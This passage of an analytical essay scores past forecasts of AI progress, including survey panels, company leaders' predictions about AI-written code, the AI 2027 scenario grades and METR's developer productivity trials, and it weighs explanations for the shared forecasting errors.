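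The forecasts that Todd reported as too low are still too low in early December. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts will still be too low at New Year, because the best score on a benchmark can't fall. Revenue would have to fall by a tenth from its July level to match the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion, which is very unlikely. Their error has probably grown since July.

Todd says that most people expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and that it had already done so in April. This is true of the public's median forecast, but METR's May score was still 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. In October, Todd thought a forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track, which suggests that AI has since passed all three medians.

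Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion is still open. Combined revenue was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, including xAI, and $100 billion in July for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. At the same percentage growth rate, it would reach about $234 billion at the end of December. If it grew by the same dollar amount each month, it would reach about $150 billion, and Todd would have been much too optimistic.

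Todd also counted three forecasts inside the intervals and two outside, both too low. That count has the same flaw, because the end-2026 forecasts that are inside so far could still miss, and the revenue forecast could miss in the other direction. A fair count will be possible in January 2027 if the scorer includes every question with an end-2026 deadline, not only those Todd discussed.

### Do superforecasters still expect the least?

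Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the groups that most underestimated AI progress. LEAP's recent surveys suggest that superforecasters may no longer expect less progress than the experts do.

| Question | Survey date | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | Mid-2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Year AI beats superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Early 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
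| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Spring 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest such task by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

Superforecasters expected much less progress than experts did on driverless cars in 2025, and slightly less progress overall. In 2026 they expected AI to reach the software and forecasting milestones about two years sooner than experts did. They may have changed their minds, or they may doubt AI more when it has to operate in the physical world. Asking both groups the driverless-car question again would help show which. A scorer who corrected the superforecasters' 2026 forecasts for the bias they showed in 2022 could easily make those forecasts worse.

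The ForecastBench question also shows how an early date can mean less than it seems to. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many panellists who gave early dates thought the milestone wouldn't mean much. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where AI has an advantage in data. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the baseline by luck. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about luck applies to any question about when the *first* system will pass a threshold.

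In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the benchmark's prediction-market questions, where systems can see the market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. If parity counts as the milestone, the superforecasters' median forecast was about two years too late and the public's about seven. If AI has to beat the baseline clearly, it may not have reached the milestone yet.

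## Scoring AI company leaders and published scenarios

Unlike survey respondents and panellists, who answer questions written by someone else, company leaders choose what to predict, often in the middle of an interview, and rarely attach a probability. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of public forecasts, evaluates 12 predictions about 2025. Only one came with a probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That didn't happen, so the prediction's Brier score is 0.36. The other 11 can't be given a Brier score unless the scorer guesses what probability each forecaster had in mind.

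These forecasts are often loosely worded. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought it likely that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would appear within a year, but didn't say what would count as one. The audience, which includes investors and policymakers, also matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much-quoted forecast about computer code in the talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He also argued there for controls on chip exports, so the forecast was part of a case to policymakers.

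AI company leaders see models before the public does, which gives them an advantage in forecasting. They can also influence the outcome. If a chief executive predicts that AI will write most of the company's code, the staff may use AI more.

Selection bias is a bigger problem for these forecasts than for surveys. The review rated ten of the 12 predictions about 2025 false or mostly false, and nine of those ten overestimated progress. The reviewer warns that people who make striking short-range predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive soon.

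### Five forecasts from four leaders

Choosing forecasts by a rule can limit this problem but not remove it. This section includes every dated forecast about AI's abilities that has come due, was made by a current or former chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI or Google, and appears in *2025 in AI predictions* or on the AI Forecast Ledger. The table includes both forecasts about code from Amodei's talk.

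| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed the deadline |
| Dario Amodei | In 12 months, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2025 | March 2026 | Not by then, even at Anthropic |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | In 2025, the first AI agents may "join the workforce" | January 2025 | December 2025 | Depends on the reading |
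| Elon Musk (xAI) | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2024 | December 2025 | Missed |
| Eric Schmidt (formerly Google) | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" are likely "in the next one year" | July 2025 | July 2026 | Right, or up to three months late |

The rule excludes Musk's later forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, failing that, "next year for sure", because the deadline for that forecast is the end of 2026.

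The AI Forecast Ledger marks the Altman forecast as missed, which is harsh because some AI agents were doing paid work in 2025. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was already bringing in more than $500 million a year by that September, while agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users. Altman was right if joining the workforce means doing some real work, but too early if it means changing the output of ordinary companies. Because he wrote "may", a strict grader could also say that no outcome would have proved him wrong.

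Schmidt's forecast did much better than most. By mid-August 2026, AI had earned perfect olympiad scores and solved more than a dozen open problems, and by October it had solved hundreds. Schmidt also expected world-class AI programmers within one or two years, and the deadline for that prediction is in 2027.

### How the scope changes the Amodei verdict

Amodei's "the code" could mean Anthropic's code or everyone's, but he was answering a question about jobs, which suggests the wider meaning. In October 2025, seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* chose the narrower meaning, which is more favorable to Amodei, and still judged the forecast probably false. AI was writing about 90% of the code on some Anthropic teams, but more like 50% across the company, counting only code that staff had merged into shared projects.

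Later figures make it possible to estimate when each reading came true.

| What "the code" covers | Share written by AI | Months from forecast to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer, the head of Claude Code | 100% since at least November 2025 | About 8 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025, over 90% by mid-2026 | Roughly 7 to 15 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 | 14 to 18 |
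| New code at Google | 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 | More than 13 |
| All software | No reliable measure | Unknown |

The engineer is Boris Cherny, whose case comes from Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. The May figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the estimate that includes scripts is from The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). The September figure is from Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, as summarised in a Chinese financial news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). That figure is for "contributions", which may not be quite the same as merged code. The Google numbers are from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

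For all software, the evidence is a patchwork:

- Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. Their data stop around the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke, so this is closer to a starting value than an outcome.
- In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals that EconoTimes describes, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.
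- *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found an explicit AI label on 5.3% of changes to widely used open-source software in July 2026, up from 0.5% a year earlier. People often use AI without labelling it, so the true share is higher.
- The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the forecast soon after the six-month deadline. Claude gave it an F, and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that companies put into use.

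Each of these measures something different, but the 2025 figures all fall far short of 90%. On the wide reading, Amodei's forecast was clearly wrong at the deadline, and nobody can say how late it will prove to be.

The score depends as much on how many months of delay are allowed as on the scope. With no extra time, the forecast fails on every row of the table. With three extra months, it succeeds for one engineer and perhaps for Anthropic's code in the broadest sense. With 12, it also succeeds for Anthropic's merged code. Almost any forecast of something that eventually happens will come true given enough extra time, so scorers have to set the allowance before anyone looks at the outcome.

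Amodei graded the forecast more generously. In an autumn 2025 interview he called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added, when pressed, that this held on many teams but "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the first part. Redwood Research concluded that Amodei's offhand figures deserve less trust than precise statements in the company's formal documents. That seems sensible for any leader, since companies face penalties for misleading investors in securities filings.

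Redwood Research also shows how to score a forecast without a stated probability. If "three to six months" means a median of about 4.5 months, Amodei was in effect giving a 65% chance of success within six. The forecast failed, so its log score is ln(0.35) = −1.05. A sceptic who gave a 25% chance of success would score −0.29. Because this method assigns a probability the forecaster never stated, it's best to try several plausible ones. At 55%, the score would be −0.80, still much worse than the sceptic's.

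Even a correct forecast of this share is weak evidence about jobs. AI makes low-value code easy to produce, which raises AI's share of the total without raising useful output by much. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

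### Todd's delay rule

As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests expecting something in six to 18 months if leaders say it will happen in six.

The rule is ambiguous for any other period. The delay could multiply the stated wait by up to three or add up to 12 months to it. Both versions give the same result for a six-month forecast, but they diverge quickly for longer ones.

| Forecast | Latest date if the wait triples | Latest date if the delay is 12 months | What happened |
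|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of code | September 2026 | September 2026 | Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026 |
| Amodei, essentially all code | March 2028 | March 2027 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |
| Altman, agents at work | End of 2027 | End of 2026 | Depends on the reading |
| Musk, smarter than any human | End of 2027 or later | End of 2026 | Not yet, on most readings |
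| Schmidt, mathematicians | July 2028 | July 2027 | Between July and October 2026 |

Schmidt's forecast easily fits the rule. Amodei's 90% forecast barely fits, and only for Anthropic's own code. If his forecast is read as 4.5 months, the middle of the range, tripling it gives a limit of late April 2026, which the merged-code figure missed. The other three forecasts don't yet count for or against the rule, though Musk's will count against the 12-month version at New Year unless opinion about AI changes very fast.

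That is weak support, and it isn't independent, because Todd proposed the rule in October 2026, after seeing how these forecasts had turned out. A proper test needs forecasts that come due later, such as Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Adding 12 months to that forecast allows until early 2028, while tripling the wait allows until about 2031, which is too loose to be much use to a planner.

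The rule gets the direction right for this small set. Amodei expected considerably faster progress than occurred, with a pace ratio of 0.33 to 0.43 for Anthropic's merged code, and Schmidt expected slightly faster progress, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1. The researchers who expected a Millennium Prize-class solution in 2054 had a pace ratio of about 17, so their error was in the opposite direction and far larger. However, AI surprised people most in mathematics, so the contrast would be smaller on a typical question.

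### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

Scenarios are easier to score than interviews because their authors commit to dozens of numbers at once. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with events up to the end of 2025. They calculated a pace ratio for each of 15 numerical predictions, grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. Overall, they estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's speed.

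The results varied widely. The pace ratios for SWE-Bench Verified and valuation below are calculated from the published figures.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, from 72% | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Leading company's valuation, from $300bn | $500bn in June 2025 | $500bn in October 2025 | About 0.33 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | About $20bn | Slightly above 1 |
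| Length of coding task done 80% of the time | A rising curve | METR's measurements | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | A rising multiple | The graders' own estimate | 0.17 |

The average depends on whether categories or individual predictions get equal weight. Averaging the categories gives between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on the method. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. If those seven averaged 1, the other eight would have averaged 0.53. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power companies buy. That is reasonable, but a company planning data centres would want the computing figures alone.

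Coding tasks have two values because the graph that the team published with the scenario mistakenly showed a curve that its forecasting model had never produced. METR's measurements rose at 0.66 times the speed of that curve, but at 1.04 times the speed of a typical model run in which AI overtakes the best human coders in March 2027, as in the scenario. Readers saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the fair grade for the public forecast. The 1.04 value is more useful for judging whether the model's reasoning holds up.

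According to a comment on Second Thoughts by one of the graders, the 17% figure for research speed-up is low mostly because the forecasters changed their minds about the level of speed-up, not its rate of growth. To take invented numbers, suppose they had thought in April 2025 that AI tools made research 1.3 times as fast, and predicted 1.9 times by the end of the year. They later decide that the true starting figure was 1.05 and the year-end figure is 1.4. Measured from the original start, progress is 0.1 out of an expected 0.6, a pace ratio of 0.17. Measured from the corrected start, it is 0.35 out of 0.6, or 0.58. The AI Futures Project has conceded that the grade was arguably too harsh.

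Other graders reached different figures. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, about six months after the scenario was published, put progress roughly one month behind it. That implies a pace ratio of a little over 0.8. But the assessment relied largely on the scenario's descriptions of events, which are easier to match than its numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found most of the descriptions on pace, and admitted that one was already true when they published the scenario.

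### Later grades, and revenue

By July 2026, a preliminary regrade had raised the 65% figure to about 75%. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were averaged, and used 75% as its working figure.

Some of the rise from 65% to 75% came from a change in which predictions were graded. The August grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very low SWE-Bench result, which would raise the average even if nothing else had changed. It also dropped the mostly on-schedule computing predictions for late 2025, which would lower the average. Without both lists graded side by side, a reader can't tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress.

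Revenue has run further ahead of the scenario over time, even though critics dismissed the scenario as wildly aggressive. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 11% above the prediction. For September 2026, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year, and Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion, 1.7 times as much. The log-ratio error grew from about +0.1 to +0.54 in nine months.

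The misses in the other direction are mostly about politics and public opinion. The authors call public concern about AI their biggest error, since the survey they chose to track it showed no increase. In their mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI companies, which doesn't seem to have happened. They also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by the end of 2025 the gap between the top American companies was roughly zero to two months.

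Few of the major predictions in a second scenario are settled after two years. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Only the verdict on the wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade, is close to final. The grader also states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

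### Why a most-likely path can't be graded as a median

*AI 2027* describes the path its authors thought most likely, which statisticians call the mode. The median is the date with a 50% chance on either side. For AI milestones, the mode usually comes earlier than the median, because a milestone can't arrive before now but could take decades.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 25% after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028. If these probabilities are calibrated, the milestone will arrive later than the most likely year 65% of the time and earlier only 10% of the time. A scorer who treated 2027 as the median would usually conclude that an unbiased forecaster had been too optimistic.

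Real progress should therefore be slower than in *AI 2027* even if its forecasters had no bias, and their medians suggest how much slower. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication. The forecasters' rough median for that milestone at the time was 2028. If that means the middle of the year, 39 months after publication, the expected pace ratio is 23/39 = 0.59. Lifland's median was 2030, which implies about 0.37. The actual grades of 0.65 and 0.75 are higher than both. So although the scenario looks over-optimistic when graded as a median forecast, the grades suggest, if anything, that the forecasters' medians were too late.

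This comparison is rough because it assumes that progress would be slower than the scenario by the same proportion throughout, whereas the authors may have expected most of the delay near the end, when AI has to take over the hardest parts of research. The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption when it stretches the scenario to fit the data. At 65% of the predicted speed, the events of 2027 would spread from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then moved those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

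A long scenario is also very likely to go wrong somewhere. If each of ten steps has an independent 70% chance of happening as written, the whole story has less than a 3% chance. One failed step is therefore almost no evidence of poor forecasting. Scenario writers could make scoring much easier by giving their median forecast beside each number in the story.

### Annual predictions: the State of AI Report

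The State of AI Report publishes bold, checkable predictions every year. Its 48% hit rate over 69 predictions doesn't show whether they were well calibrated, because its authors, like company leaders, choose what to predict and give no probabilities. They mostly pick unusual events, and someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score higher but tell readers less.

Yearly scores, with half credit for partial hits, range from 44% to 75%. With about ten predictions a year, chance alone would typically move a year's score by around 16 points, so neither the best year nor the weak 2025 set shows a change in skill. Differences between topics are somewhat more believable. In the State of AI Report's analysis of the 59 predictions made up to 2024, the score was 75% for what AI companies and their customers would do, 63% for research, and 44% for hardware. Geopolitics and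 investment both scored 38%, but had only four predictions each.

The authors think their misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the American trade war with China within a year, but it only became central by 2022. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which also came true after the deadline. Both predictions were too early, as Amodei's was. Their worst recent miss was too pessimistic, since they expected investment in humanoid robots to tail off and it didn't.

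## Testing explanations for a shared error

Forecasters have underestimated AI on some questions and overestimated it on others, so an explanation for their errors has to account for both. The clearest overestimates are about whether AI makes people work faster, which METR has tested in two trials.

### What happened when developers used AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, which tested AI tools from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, using AI to write longer code or split the work into smaller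 pieces couldn't make them look more productive.

The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR also offered economists and machine-learning experts up to $50 or $100 each for accurate forecasts of the overall effect. All three groups expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. The errors below are log ratios, with overestimates negative as before.

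| Who made the estimate | People | Expected change in time | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 34 | −39% | −0.67 |
| Machine-learning experts | 54 | −38% | −0.65 |
| Developers, before the tasks | 16 | −24% | −0.45 |
| Developers, after the trial | 16 | −20% | −0.40 |

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specific to AI. After months of using the tools, they still thought AI had saved them time. The forecasts from the 88 outside experts count as only one test because they all concern the same result. Chance differences between tasks don't explain the experts' error, though, because the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, and even 2% longer is far from their forecast of 38% shorter.

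Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the result and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew the code very well, and the projects were large and complex, at over a million lines on average. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects. Most of these factors don't apply to small new projects, so the same forecasts might have been about right for those.

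In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, reports an overall speed-up of 6%, and 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

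The second trial doesn't make the forecasts correct, because they were about the earlier tools. But it suggests that their main error may have been timing, much like Amodei's forecast about code. The 24% saving that developers forecast is not far from the 18% that returning developers saved with later tools.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but their answers can't show whether a forecast was right. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. When asked one version of the question, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup in the first trial, where developers wrongly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported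 the smallest gains of any group.

The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data, and doing those quickly adds little value. A forecast question about productivity should therefore specify whether it means speed or value.

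### Which way the errors run

| Kind of outcome | Example | Usual error | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | MATH in June 2022: forecast 12.7%, outcome 50.3% | Too little progress expected | SWE-Bench Verified, where forecasts were too high |
| Mathematics outside benchmarks | Millennium Prize-class problem: forecast about 2054, solved in 2026 | Far too little progress expected | Eric Schmidt's 2025 forecast |
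| Company revenue | Three companies at the end of 2025: forecast $16bn, outcome $30.4bn | Too little growth expected | Todd's $225bn forecast for 2026, still open |
| Economic output and jobs | No large effect expected by now | About right | Few forecasts have come due |
| Workplace productivity | METR's first trial: forecasts of 24% to 39% less time, outcome 19% more | Too much progress expected | Perhaps forecasts about later tools |
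| Public concern | Americans naming technology as the top problem: forecast 2%, outcome 0.625% | Too much change expected | None with a known outcome |

The top three rows draw on many more forecasts than the bottom two, which depend almost entirely on one trial and one opinion poll. A cause that made people either underestimate everything or overestimate everything would not fit this table.

### Mistakes about the trend

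Todd blames the forecasts that were too slow on two habits, one of which was thinking of benchmark scores in percentage points. Scores tend to rise more steadily in log-odds, and on that scale a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is nearly as big as one from 10% to 20% (0.81) and much bigger than one from 10% to 12% (0.20). Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two points a year will soon be forecasting scores that are far too low.

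If people forecast in straight lines, their forecasts should be too low when scores start low, and too high when scores start high and have little room to improve. The AI Digest survey results roughly fit this pattern. Respondents' forecasts were too high on SWE-Bench Verified, which started at 55%, and too low on the three benchmarks that started lower, although the gap on FrontierMath was tiny. But on OSWorld, respondents forecast a much higher score than a straight line would give, and the actual score was higher still. Straight-line forecasting can't explain the revenue error either, because many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, according to Epoch AI.

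Todd's other mistake was to expect progress to slow after it had sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

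If progress ran at 1.9 times the old speed and people expected 1.45 times, this mistake would produce a pace ratio of 1.9/1.45, or 1.3. If they expected a full return to the old speed, the ratio would be 1.9. Measured in log-odds, the AI Digest pace ratios were 1.4 on OSWorld and 1.9 on Cybench, so this explanation could account for both. It can't account for the forecast of 2054 for a Millennium Prize-class problem, which had a pace ratio of about 17.

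LEAP's median expert expected progress on LiveCodeBench Pro to slow. When the panel answered in late 2025, the best score was about 7%, and the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Repeating the first year's expected gain every year would give 43% by 2030 if the gain is measured in percentage points and 81% if it is measured in log-odds, both above the experts' forecast.

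The timing of the LEAP experts' forecasts may have mattered. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, expectations of early general AI surged after the first reasoning models, then fell below their starting level in the second half of 2025. LEAP's experts gave their LiveCodeBench forecasts during that slump and missed by at least 1.11 in log-odds. The panel's forecasts in spring 2026, after the mood had begun to change, look much closer so far, but they were about a different measure, so they are only weak evidence that timing mattered.

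A more mundane explanation is that forecasters used out-of-date starting values. If AI Digest respondents had applied the same growth to the better estimate of starting revenue, their revenue error would have been about half as large on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's account in Planned Obsolescence supports this. Cotra first suspected a misreading of the question, which asked for December's revenue times 12 and not the year's total. Cotra had misread it, but then realised that this made no difference because the forecast had come from multiplying the survey's starting figure.

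Outdated starting values should always make forecasts of a growing quantity too low. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents saw a starting score that OpenAI had just beaten, yet their forecasts were too high. The forecasts for METR's trial and the Millennium Prize-class problem did not involve a starting value.

### One acceleration, or several

Forecasters may have made no particular mistake. If AI progress sped up for reasons nobody could have known, they would have underestimated progress on every question that depends on AI's abilities at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this explanation, finding strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. For those three, two separate straight lines predicted held-out data best.

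A single acceleration in 2024 can't explain all the forecast errors, because the big surprise on the MATH benchmark came in June 2022. There must have been at least two surprises, one from large language models and another from reasoning models. Two surprises in the same direction are weak evidence of a lasting bias, since two coin tosses match half the time.

There may have been a third acceleration. Cotra forecast that Epoch AI's index would reach 169 by the end of 2026. The index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra was forecasting that the faster trend would continue. The forecast also implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath's original problems, which Cotra lowered to 80% because progress tends to slow near the top. By September the score was 94%. If that figure covers the same problems, the error is +1.4 in log-odds. Cotra wasn't thinking linearly or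 expecting a return to the earlier, slower trend. Progress in mathematics probably accelerated again, although one benchmark isn't enough evidence that AI progress in general did.

Acceleration is hard to reconcile with the first METR trial. Faster progress should have made forecasts of time savings too low, but they were too high.

### New benchmarks and tuned models

Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within one to three years, so questions about new benchmarks tend to cover the period of fastest improvement. A benchmark's creators can also make forecasters too cautious. Planned Obsolescence recalls that MATH's creators reported scores rising very slowly as models grew, and thought substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models. Anyone who believed them had good reason to forecast 13%.

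This probably explains some of the benchmark errors, but it does not apply to revenue or to unsolved problems in mathematics, where forecasters also expected too little.

AI companies also train models to do well on the tests that people watch. Sarma and colleagues describe this, along with test questions leaking into training data, as a reason why benchmarks lose their value. If forecasters had overlooked this training, they should have underestimated scores most on the most-watched benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, the opposite happened. Anthropic often put SWE-Bench Verified first when announcing a model, and some respondents, expecting companies to optimise for it, forecast scores that were too high. On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting strong hacking abilities, and their forecasts were much too low. In both cases, respondents seem to have overestimated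 how much companies' incentives would affect reported scores.

Tuning can't explain AI's solutions to open problems either, because there are no known answers to train on. But tuning might help explain why benchmark scores rose while developers slowed down. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a fix for the projects in the trial, but left out documentation and tests or broke the projects' style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count those fixes as successes.

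### Who was forecasting

Expecting little change is usually wise on geopolitical questions, but superforecasters who carried that habit over to AI would underestimate its progress. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts thought the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. According to the State of AI Report, someone has already spent over $1 billion on one. A reader of Planned Obsolescence pointed out that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs only slightly. The superforecasters' habit may have spread to the experts.

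But the same superforecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, and by 2026 they were forecasting earlier dates for some AI milestones than the experts. If habit was the problem in 2022, they seem to have adjusted.

Commercial incentives should make people with something to sell too optimistic and leave everyone else unaffected. That fits the company leaders but not the METR trial, where economists, mostly academics and students, forecast a 39% time saving and machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies, forecast 38%. The incentive to exaggerate should also be strongest for revenue, yet even *AI 2027* forecast too little revenue for September 2026.

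Selection should lead enthusiasts to expect too much progress and sceptics too little. The AI Digest survey shows some sign of this, as people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores, though they were about as accurate as everyone else. AI Futures Project staff, who expect fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and their worst results came from overestimating SWE-Bench Verified and RE-Bench. Yet this enthusiastic group of respondents still badly underestimated revenue. Selection can explain why one group's forecasts are higher than another's, but not why they all missed in the same direction.

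Selection can also distort the outcomes that forecasts are scored against. METR's second trial lost the developers who relied on AI most, so its measured time savings are probably too small. Forecasts scored against that result will look more over-optimistic than they were.

### Causes that need better questions

Several of these causes produce the same errors on the questions people have asked so far. Different questions could separate them.

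| Possible causes | Why they look alike | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking in straight lines, or new benchmarks | Both make forecasts too low when scores are low | Show half the forecasters past scores in percentage points and half in log-odds. The log-odds group will do better only if straight lines are the problem. |
| Expecting the trend to fall back, or a further acceleration | Both leave forecasts below the outcome | Also ask for a forecast that assumes the current trend continues. If that is too low as well, progress accelerated. |
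| An old starting value, or underestimating growth | Both make the final figure too low | Ask for the expected growth as well as the final figure, and correct the starting value later. |
| Habits from slow-moving questions, or scepticism about AI | Both lower superforecasters' figures | Ask the same people about fast-growing things other than AI. Habit would lower those forecasts too. |
| Tuning to benchmarks, or real skill | Both raise scores | Test the same models on new, private problems of equal difficulty. Tuned models will do worse on them. |

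Showing each half of the forecasters a different chart has a big advantage over comparing past records, because both halves forecast the same outcome. An unforeseen acceleration therefore can't explain a difference between them, and a handful of benchmarks in a single year might be enough. Asking for a forecast that assumes the trend continues is less conclusive because forecasters may disagree about what the current trend is, so the organiser should state it in the question.

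### Is AI less useful than its abilities suggest?

A popular view is that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how useful it will be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a case for it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were training models on particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they weren't, general AI was not imminent. Epoch AI quotes his summary that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

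The first METR trial and the Metaculus results by category support this view. The revenue forecasts are the main evidence against it. The AI Digest respondents were roughly right about benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Cotra overestimated most of the benchmarks and predicted revenue of about $17 billion, but the outcome was about $30.5 billion. Cotra noted that this pattern was the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

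Cotra then forecast $110 billion for the same three companies at the end of 2026. Two of them had together reached $100 billion by July, so the actual total will probably exceed this forecast too, but stay well inside Cotra's range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

Revenue measures what customers will pay, and customers can be wrong about what they are getting. The developers in the first trial thought AI was saving them time while it was slowing them down, and people like them would have renewed their subscriptions. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries. So the revenue record is evidence against the claim that people overestimated demand for AI, but they may still have overestimated its effect on productivity.

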